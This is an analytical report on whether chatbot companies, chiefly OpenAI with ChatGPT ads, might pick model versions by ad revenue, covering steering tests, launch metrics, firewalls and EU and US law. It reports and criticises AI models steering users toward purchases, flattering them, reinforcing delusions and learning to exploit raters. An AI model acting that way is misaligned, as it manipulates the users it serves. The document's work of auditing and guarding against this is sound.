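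*PersonaChatBench* (2026) has a suitable design for the simulated users. In most of its tests, users with different personalities continue from the same saved opening. The assistant never receives the user's private description, and the simulated user never receives the scoring criteria. Withholding the criteria is especially important in a steering test, because a simulator that had them might start talking about products unprompted.

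Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports that they tend to reveal their whole goal in the opening message. This leaves the assistant less to ask about, so a replay test could underestimate steering. A simulator that accepted every offer would make the test more likely to overestimate it. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people but calls real users the gold standard. Testers could give a sample of the openings to volunteers and check whether the same version looks more commercial.

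Tests are easiest to run through the API, the connection that software developers use, but the results may not apply to the app. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, from GPT-4o through the API as in ChatGPT. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and ChatGPT showed more of the behaviour. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 real shopping questions to both the API and the app. On average, only 12% of the websites cited appeared in both answers. An API test could also miss a system prompt chosen through a revenue test, if the company used that prompt only in the app.

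The same service can answer the same question differently each time. When each question was asked three times, assistants were inconsistent about whether they called some product the best for 27% to 40% of questions, depending on the service. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), the scores chatbots gave differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, although the order of the questions also changed daily. Testers should therefore repeat each opening and spread the repeats over several days.

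### Comparisons with paying users and older models

A difference between model versions does not by itself show that selection by revenue caused it, so testers need to compare cases where the pressure from revenue should differ. The results of each comparison could also have other causes.

| Comparison | Other explanations for a difference | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Successive versions | New training data, or a change in web search, the simulator or the judge | Retest an unchanged open model each time |
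| Free and paying accounts | Larger models, more tools or different routing for subscribers | Include Go, a paid plan with ads |
| Current model and a frozen older one | Better general ability, or knowledge of newer products | Test several older models, to see whether the trend began before ads |

Comparing free and paying accounts can't detect selection if both groups use the same model. If they use different models, any difference in the responses may come from the models' size or cost. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested only one subscription tier per service and warns that routing by tier may produce different results.

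The comparison with an older model depends on the older model staying the same. Kirgis and colleagues compared how often one GPT-5 API name produced harmful behaviours and protective ones, such as disagreeing with the user, in August and October 2025. Harmful behaviours were about ten times as common as protective ones in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October. The name referred to the latest chat model, so some change was to be expected.

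Using a dated model name should reduce the risk of unannounced changes, but it may not eliminate it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect in eight runs with a dated GPT-4o model in May and no effect in eight runs in June. The paper attributes the change to a silent update. A software fault could also produce exactly zero in every run, though the researchers checked the procedure and the model name.

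The API can also stay the same while the app changes. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how chatbots judged pseudo-science. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored an average of 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. Three months later the API score was 75.0, but 13 of 15 web runs scored zero. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that nothing in an audit result shows that it has expired. *Silent Updates* (2026) surveys ways to detect unannounced updates from a model's outputs, but detecting an update doesn't reveal the reason for it.

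Outsiders can save an open model's weights to compare with later versions, but they can't save ChatGPT's. OpenAI could compare versions properly with a *holdout*, a random group of users who stay on an old version for a long time. But the difference would include everything that had changed since the old version, so OpenAI would still need its launch log to separate the effects of choosing which versions to launch from the effects of training.

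### What existing benchmarks measure

None of the main benchmarks for manipulative chatbots measures how a conversation drifts toward shopping. *DarkBench* (2025) uses single questions rather than whole conversations. Its "brand bias" questions test whether a model favours its own maker's products, and its "user retention" questions come from users looking for friendship.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) uses long conversations, including a 15-turn trip-planning task. To measure whether people went along with manipulative suggestions, the researchers planted them at chosen turns and followed each with a decision. Because the aim was to test tools that warn users, the benchmark measures responses to planted manipulation, not how often an ordinary model steers users. The planted suggestions could still help calibrate a steering test.

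A single measurement of how often a model does something is also hard to interpret without earlier ones to compare it with. In the shopping audit, ChatGPT asked a clarifying question in 82% of the answers that named a product. Gemini did so in 94%, although Google had said in January that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app. Frequent clarifying questions are therefore poor evidence that a company selected its model for ad revenue.

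### The claim that ChatGPT changed 46 days before the ads announcement

*ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, is an attempt to detect commercial influence on ChatGPT from outside OpenAI. Seer analysed 206,412 ChatGPT responses tracked for 43 brands between 14 November 2025 and 22 January 2026. From about 1 December, the average number of citations per response rose from 5.7 to 10.4. Seer concluded that OpenAI had spent more than six weeks secretly preparing ChatGPT for ads, which it announced on 16 January.

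The jump in citations is large enough that something probably changed, either in ChatGPT or in how the tracking software recorded citations, but an ordinary update to the model or its web search could have caused it. OpenAI was also under pressure from Google. Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, quotes an analyst at the web-traffic firm Similarweb who saw ChatGPT's traffic dip in November and December as Gemini grew. Altman's December memo on improving ChatGPT is further evidence that OpenAI had reasons other than ads to change the product.

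The season is another possible explanation, at least for why different brands appeared. Seer's baseline lasted only 17 days and included Black Friday, while the next month included Christmas shopping. Seer had no control group, such as the same prompts sent to Gemini or a set of prompts with no commercial value. Its low p-values make chance an unlikely explanation for the changes, but they don't show what caused them.

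Some of the other evidence is weaker. Seer reports that "advice" queries grew by 31%, but these were prompts it was tracking, so the growth may reflect a change in the prompts or their labels. It also stresses that 24 of 43 brands (55.8%) lost visibility, meaning they appeared in fewer answers, but at least that many would do so about 27% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Seer interpreted both a rise in average visibility in December and a fall in January as preparation for ads. The agency also sells its research and recommends continuous tracking of AI answers, so it benefits from the conclusion.

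OpenAI couldn't have chosen that version of ChatGPT by measured ad revenue, even if it made the change to prepare for ads. ChatGPT showed its first ads in February 2026, more than two months after the change.

### The fall in time spent

Apptopia estimates that daily time per active ChatGPT user fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between March and May 2026, a drop of 18.3%. Among the most engaged tenth of users, the drop was 14.5%, according to Digiday. Time spent had been broadly stable in the first weeks after ads began.

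Ads may have driven some people away, but they are unlikely to explain the whole fall. In March, fewer than 20% of users saw an ad on a given day. For those users alone to account for the fall, each would have had to spend about 23 minutes less, nearly all of the average user's time. Ads became more common by May, and people might also use ChatGPT less on days when they see none, so ads could still have had a smaller effect.

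New users could have lowered the average without anyone changing their habits. Sensor Tower (2026), another analytics firm, reported that ChatGPT's app reached one billion monthly users in May. If existing users stayed at 25.2 minutes and new users averaged five, new users would have to make up about 23% of daily users to explain the whole fall. That seems like a lot for ten weeks, but a smaller influx could explain part of the fall.

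Competition probably contributed too. ChatGPT's share of the audience for AI assistants fell below 50% for the first time in March, according to Sensor Tower. Kantrowitz reports that Apptopia found 20% of chatbot users had at least two chatbot apps by the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. Someone who moved half of their questions to Gemini would still count as an active ChatGPT user but would spend less time there.

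A political backlash also occurred just before the period began. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that uninstalls rose by about 295% on 28 February, after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Some people who kept the app may have used it less. Other possible causes are the end of the academic year, a move from phones to computers, and better answers that took less time to get.

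The fall in time per user is equally hard to use as evidence about model selection. It doesn't rule out selection for engagement, because time per user could have fallen even further with other models. It is even weaker evidence about selection for ad revenue, because that revenue can rise while conversations get shorter. Separate figures for Plus subscribers, who see no ads, would help isolate the effect of seeing ads, but not the effect of choosing models by revenue.

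## Rules that would keep revenue out of model choice

An auditor might have to examine dozens of launches to detect selection by revenue in a model's behaviour. Keeping revenue out of the decision is easier. A company can restrict which figures its model teams see and which users take part in tests, and it can set a rule for choosing between two versions that tie. Revenue can still influence the choice under each of these rules, mainly because it correlates with other things that companies measure.

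### Hiding revenue from the people who choose

The simplest safeguard is a metric firewall, under which the people who choose between versions get test reports that omit ad revenue, ad clicks and the number of ads shown. In the camping case, that would remove the only reason to prefer B. The firewall costs little to build, but the company gives up the extra revenue. For OpenAI, a 3% gain would grow from about $30 million a year to $3 billion if ads reached its 2030 projection, so the temptation to drop the rule will grow with the ad business.

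Google reportedly has a firewall between search and ads that keeps revenue out of ranking decisions. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Team Launched Changes That Negatively Impacted Revenue Substantially*, a Google engineer recalls helping to launch ranking changes that cost the company a lot of revenue. He wrote that revenue projections played no part in the decision, and that he learned of the loss only months later, through gossip that "ads had to scramble." Versions of those changes were still in use. He is one employee defending his employer, but if he is right, a company that depends on advertising can release changes that lose money and keep them.

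Despite the firewall, Google declared a "Code Yellow" in February 2019 because it feared missing its quarterly goal for search revenue, according to antitrust testimony reported in The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023). For seven weeks, engineers from the search and Chrome teams investigated why queries had slowed. They could help raise revenue without seeing any revenue figures, because more queries meant more ads.

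Search Engine Land's *Google Ads, Search and Chrome bosses discussed to boost ad revenue* quotes an email in which Dischler, an ads executive who wanted changes that would increase queries, asked, "Are there other ranking tweaks we can push out very quickly?" The email doesn't show that the search team agreed. Gizmodo reported that Ben Gomes, then head of search, worried in his own emails that his team was "getting too close to the money".

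The selection formula gives a rough estimate of how much pressure remains when a company uses a substitute like this. In the worked example, a commercial trait had a correlation of 0.3 with revenue, and choosing the best of four versions moved it by 0.216 standard deviations a round. If the company hid revenue but chose by engagement, and engagement had a correlation of 0.2 with the same trait and was measured as reliably as revenue, the shift would fall to 0.144, two thirds of its original size.

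More of the shift could remain in practice, because engagement is easier to measure than revenue. The reliability figures given earlier were about 0.7 for revenue and 0.99 for breadth, the share of days on which someone uses the product. With those figures, hiding the revenue figures would leave an expected shift of 1.03 × 0.99 × 0.2, or 0.204, which is 94% of the original.

A stricter firewall would also hide from the model team any engagement on subjects that carry ads. Model B would then get no credit for the tent conversations it started. But the team would lose engagement data on many useful conversations, so it might not notice if a new version had become worse at helping people choose a laptop. Some engagement driven by these subjects would still be counted. A user who returns to the app because of a tent comparison and then asks about homework would count as a returning user.

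### Testing on people who see no ads

A company could also choose between model versions by testing them only on people who see no ads, so the test would produce no ad revenue that could influence the choice. OpenAI already has such users among its paying subscribers. But they probably ask for different things than free users do, so a version that suits them may suit free users less well.

Randomly chosen free users, with ads switched off during the test, would be a fairer sample. With 160,000 users per version, enough to detect a 1% difference in breadth, a week-long test of four versions would cost only about $13,000 in lost ad revenue.

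Even under this rule, models could still be selected for engagement. B's offers to compare tents lead to extra turns whether or not an ad appears beside them, so a launch rule that rewards more turns would favour B among ad-free users too.

Ad-free tests also don't show how users react to answers and ads together. Someone might welcome an offer to compare tents but find the same offer pushy when it appears above a tent ad. The company would need a second, smaller test with ads on, and could use it to reject a version that drew complaints, but not to save a failing version because it earned more revenue.

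### Writing the launch rule before the test

People who look at many metrics and decide afterwards which ones matter can often justify the version they already wanted. Suppose a manager prefers version B, but the two versions are identical. With twelve independent metrics and the usual 5% threshold, B has a 26% chance of showing a statistically significant lead on at least one. A manager who has heard that B earns more could cite that lead without mentioning money.

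Writing launch criteria before the test would keep revenue from influencing which model is chosen. The criteria should name the deciding measure, the acceptable margins for the other measures, and the length of the test. The tie-break rule matters most for excluding ad revenue, because near-ties are common among models that pass screening. The rule could be to keep the current version or to draw lots.

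Writing the criteria in advance leaves less flexibility when a test turns up something nobody expected. A sensible compromise is to let people depart from the criteria to reject a version, but never to release one that failed. A team could still repeat a test until its favourite passed, so the company has to record every run. The criteria can also include revenue, in which case writing them down makes selection by revenue visible but doesn't prevent it.

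### GitHub Copilot's scorecard

Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams (2026) give an unusually detailed account of such criteria in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. The teams wanted a single model to replace three that suggested code while a programmer typed, and they tested 24 candidates on live users in two phases.

Each test produced a scorecard of twelve metrics, none of which is revenue. Four count the suggestions each user was shown, accepted, dismissed or ignored. Two count the accepted characters that users hadn't undone after 30 seconds and after five minutes. Another is the share of users who accepted suggestions on at least two days. The rest cover delays, computing work and the use of stored suggestions.

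The teams set the targets before each test, and most tests ran for at least a week. A candidate passed only if it achieved its intended improvement without a statistically significant regression in the guardrail metrics. Before releasing a candidate that passed, the teams also considered how uncertain the results were and what staff found when they used it themselves.

One candidate in the first phase passed every guardrail but didn't ship. Staff noticed that it wrote the right code in the wrong place, for example putting a new password field before the email field instead of after it. Engineers added 355 corrected examples to the training data, each repeated five times, built a separate grader for this fault and trained the model further. Most candidates rejected in the first phase had faults like this one, while most of those rejected in the second phase failed on their metrics.

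The final model regressed on the guardrails when Microsoft tested it alone. The table compares it with the models it replaced. The figures in brackets are the margins of a 95% confidence interval.

| Metric | New model alone | New model with four editor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | +2.9% (±7.5) | +4.4% (±7.4) |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.2% (±12.2) | −10.1% (±9.9) |
| Ignored suggestions | +9.3% (±6.9) | +5.6% (±6.1) |
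| Characters kept after five minutes | −11.6% (±7.8) | −2.4% (±6.0) |
| Users accepting on two or more days | +2.0% (±4.0) | +2.9% (±2.5) |
| Delay before a suggestion appears | −10.8% (±1.6) | −11.0% (±1.1) |

Microsoft released the model with four changes to the editor. One kept ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form, and in a separate comparison this change alone cut dismissals by 22%. The guardrails therefore led to a better product around the model, which benefited users.

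The scorecard's rule against significant regressions has a weakness that a chat company should avoid copying. The rule is easier to pass with a small test, because small tests rarely produce significant results. In the released version, the interval for characters kept after five minutes runs from −8.4% to +3.6%, so the true effect could be a loss of 8%. A guardrail with a stated margin of 5% would require the whole interval to lie above −5%, and this version would have failed it. A team that wants to launch would then have a reason to run a larger test.

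*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* acknowledges that a statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that two versions are equal. It also notes that the fall in dismissals isn't significant after correcting for the twelve metrics tested, and that picking the best of many candidates can exaggerate the reported effects.

A chat assistant should also have a guardrail on commercial steering, measured by replaying the same opening messages with each version. The company should compare every version with the same early version, so that small rises can't add up unnoticed. Strict margins need large samples. Detecting a 2% relative rise in commercial conversations would take about 650,000 replays per version, 25 times as many as detecting a 10% rise would.

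A limit on steering would also penalize helpful suggestions, such as telling a first-time camper to bring a sleeping mat. It can cover only the habits someone thought to count. Chat users mostly ignore an unwanted offer, so they leave no record like the keystroke a programmer uses to dismiss a bad suggestion.

### A veto for reviewers, and long holdouts

Microsoft's staff had something close to a veto over Copilot candidates. After withdrawing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to let testers' concerns block a launch. A veto lets people stop a model because of faults that they notice and metrics miss. However, review takes time, and reviewers can block a good version because it isn't to their taste. Managers can also decide to tolerate a fault. The final Copilot model failed one of 19 test cases that Microsoft had built from earlier faults, and the company released it after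 judging the impact limited.

Reviewers are unlikely to notice commercial steering because it changes each reply so little. A veto also lets the company keep choosing by revenue among the remaining versions. If reviewers reject one of four versions for reasons unrelated to revenue, and the company releases the highest earner of the other three, the winner's expected lead falls only from 1.03 to 0.85 standard deviations, so about 82% of the pressure remains. A veto therefore works best behind a firewall, with reviewers who don't know what any version earned.

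Long holdouts provide evidence only after a launch. They can reveal slow losses, like the ad blindness Google measured, but not harm that users never discover. Holding back 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would leave ten million people with an outdated model that OpenAI had to keep running. The holdout would also show very accurately which version earns more in the long run, so its revenue figures need the same firewall as those from a short test.

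A different kind of holdout would measure the influence of revenue directly. Whenever a company releases the version that earns the most instead of the one with the best satisfaction scores, it could keep a small group of users on that second version. Comparing this group with other users would show what users gained or lost because revenue influenced the choice.

### Separate teams and separate pay

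Another proposal, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, would have regulators mandate strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and the teams that align the model. This would stop an ads manager from informally asking colleagues for a favourable version. A company could go further and bar anyone whose bonus depends on ad revenue from launch meetings. This would make coordination worse, as it was at Google when ads staff had to scramble after a ranking change.

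The separation ends at the first manager responsible for both teams. dfewer points out that Google has put search and ads under the same senior leadership. Stock also links the teams, because employees without a revenue target still own shares, and few technology companies could hire without offering them. In his email, Dischler reminded his colleagues that a further fall in the stock price "will not be great for morale", given the cost of living near the company's offices.

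### Better measures of benefit

A company that stops choosing models by revenue and engagement needs other measures. It could use task success, users' later regret and blind ratings, which all depend less on how much commerce a conversation contains.

Task success means that people did what they came to do. Copilot's count of characters kept after five minutes is a rough measure of this, because programmers soon delete useless code. The count can be gamed, since longer suggestions raise it even if users keep the same fraction of them. For a chat assistant, even defining the task is difficult. If buying a tent counts as a success, model B again scores higher. The company should therefore define the task from the user's opening message, before the model can suggest a purchase.

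Later regret is a more useful measure for purchases that seemed fine at the time. A company could ask people a month later whether they would follow the same advice again. It would have to tell them what they missed, such as a free program that did the same job, because steering can leave people satisfied until they learn of it, as in the Kindle experiment. Such surveys are slow, and people who have left the service don't answer them. Even among about 200 of the most active Copilot users at Microsoft, only 25 replied to a survey about the new model. A company could also improve its score by asking at a favorable moment.

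In blind ratings, people would compare whole conversations without knowing which version wrote them or what each one earned. Unlike users, raters can see a short, complete answer next to one that holds something back. But they don't spend their own money, and they may prefer a friendly tone or a longer reply. Managers can also shift the results by rewriting the rating guidelines. If engineers train models on the same raters' judgments, the models will learn to exploit the raters' weaknesses, so the company needs a separate group of raters whose judgments it never uses for training.

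All of these measures probably correlate at least slightly with product suggestions, because some suggestions help users. If the correlation were 0.05, the pressure toward commercial habits would be one-sixth as strong as under an equally reliable revenue measure, and much of it might be justified.

### Knowing what a model earns without choosing by it

The model team could commit to a version before finance learns how it affects revenue. Managers will rightly object that a company can't ignore that effect, since it has to forecast cash, pay for computing power and, once public, report to investors. But it needs the figure for these tasks only after it has chosen the model. If revenue fell, the company would change its ad system, prices or costs and leave the answering model alone.

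Computing cost can stay in the launch rule. Unlike ad revenue, it is about the same for a reply about grief as for an equally long reply about shoes, so choosing the cheaper version doesn't directly favor models that change the subject.

The weak point of this arrangement is that the company can still undo a launch. Dischler also asked in the email whether it was "worth reconsidering a rollback". If a company withdraws any version that earns too little, it is using revenue as a guardrail, which still selects for revenue. Suppose the model team ignores revenue, but the company withdraws the roughly one in six versions whose revenue is more than one standard deviation below average. The remaining versions will earn, on average, 0.29 standard deviations more than the average for all versions. That is 28% of the selection pressure from picking the highest-earning of four versions.

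Meta's treatment of fraudulent advertising is a warning about how tight such a limit can be. According to Fortune (2025), Meta set a revenue "guardrail" of 0.15%, or about $135 million, on what it would lose by cracking down on suspicious ads. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* quotes the Reuters investigation behind the story, which found that the team vetting advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that could cost more. A Meta spokesman disputed this account of the figure, as PPC Land notes. Although the limit concerned advertisers rather than models, it shows how a cap on lost revenue can block changes that protect users.

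The effect of such a ceiling depends on which revenue it is based on. OpenAI was taking in about $24 billion a year at its March 2026 pace, and 0.15% of that is $36 million. Choosing A over B in the camping case would cost about $30 million, so A would just pass. If the ceiling were 0.15% of ad revenue alone, it would be $1.5 million, and A would fail by a wide margin.

Google's record suggests that a company can monitor revenue without letting it decide routine launches, but is likely to let it decide when a quarterly target is in danger. A company could plan for this by allowing a rollback only after a large loss of a stated size, say 10% of ad revenue, and requiring a written explanation to the board. It could also give managers only monthly revenue totals, not revenue by model version. Monthly totals are enough for budgeting, but seasonal swings and changing ad prices would make them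 a poor way to rank two models whose revenue differs by 3%.

### Enforcement from outside

All of these rules work only if the company keeps them, and it can drop a private rule without telling anyone. Publishing the launch criteria would make that harder. OpenAI could state which measures it uses to decide on a launch, and that nobody who chooses answering models can see ad revenue or ad clicks. Such a statement would take little effort and reveal few trade secrets, but outsiders would have to trust that it was true.

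NYU Stern's centre proposes regular independent audits of AI advertising systems and an explicit ban on paid influence over chatbot responses. dfewer also asks for independent audits, and wants the ad system to be architecturally separate from the system that writes replies. dfewer notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company checks that its answers stay independent.

As worded, most of these proposals would not cover selection by revenue. OpenAI already runs its ads on separate systems. A ban on paid influence would stop an advertiser from buying a better description of its tents, but model B involves no such payment. dfewer's proposed ban on "undisclosed commercial influence" is broader and might cover model B. To cover it clearly, a rule would have to mention the launch decision and give auditors access to the launch records as well as the ad system.

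### What current law covers

In the United States, the closest general rule is the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on deceptive practices. It applies to what companies promise but doesn't regulate how they choose models. If OpenAI chose models by ad revenue, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could argue that the company's promise of independent answers misled users. OpenAI could respond that it promised only that advertisers can't alter replies. A published promise about launch metrics would weaken that defence, so voluntary disclosure complements the law on deception.

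State law offers less. NYU Stern's centre cites California's SB-942 as an example for regulators to follow, but that law requires disclosures about AI-generated content, not about why a company chose the model that produced it.

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating what a system does to people. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

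The ban doesn't require intent. The European Commission's guidelines accept that an AI system can use manipulative techniques that no human intended, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. This matters because selection can spread a harmful behavior without anyone wanting it. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in the real world, as Privacy World (2025) notes, so an A/B test on ordinary users probably falls under the ban.

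Most commercial steering would still be legal, because an offer to compare tents isn't deceptive and an unnecessary $60 program is hardly significant harm. The guidelines treat transparent persuasion in advertising as lawful. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines also list companion systems designed to increase engagement as unlikely to cause significant harm if they don't manipulate or deceive.

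A model that steered people in financial trouble toward predatory loans would more likely be illegal, since Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Even then, the offence would be the model's effect on people, and the metric used to select it would be evidence at most.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to covering internal launch metrics. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under this law and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks at least once a year, and before it deploys features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 34 of the European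 Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) extends the assessment to the service's "related systems, including algorithmic systems".

According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the assessment must consider systems for selecting and presenting ads, and the company must keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over on request. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that an outside auditor will check compliance every year and that fines can reach 6% of global revenue. The Commission can also examine the functions behind ChatGPT. It could ask for the launch records if OpenAI used ad revenue to choose its answering models and the Commission considered that relevant to a systemic risk.

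Several things could prevent this. The designation is based on ChatGPT's web search, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the chat function could count as a related system, but this is unsettled. Commercial steering would also have to qualify as a systemic risk. The strongest legal basis is probably consumer protection, which the law includes among the fundamental rights a company must consider. Researchers vetted by regulators will be able to request data on such risks, which could help with the outside tests, though asking for internal launch decisions would be a new kind of request.

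The first round of risk assessments and audits of other large services was not specific about data, metrics and methods, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*. A similarly vague assessment of ChatGPT could describe its ad labels at length without mentioning how OpenAI chooses its models. None of the laws discussed here requires a company to keep revenue out of that choice or to publish the measures it uses.
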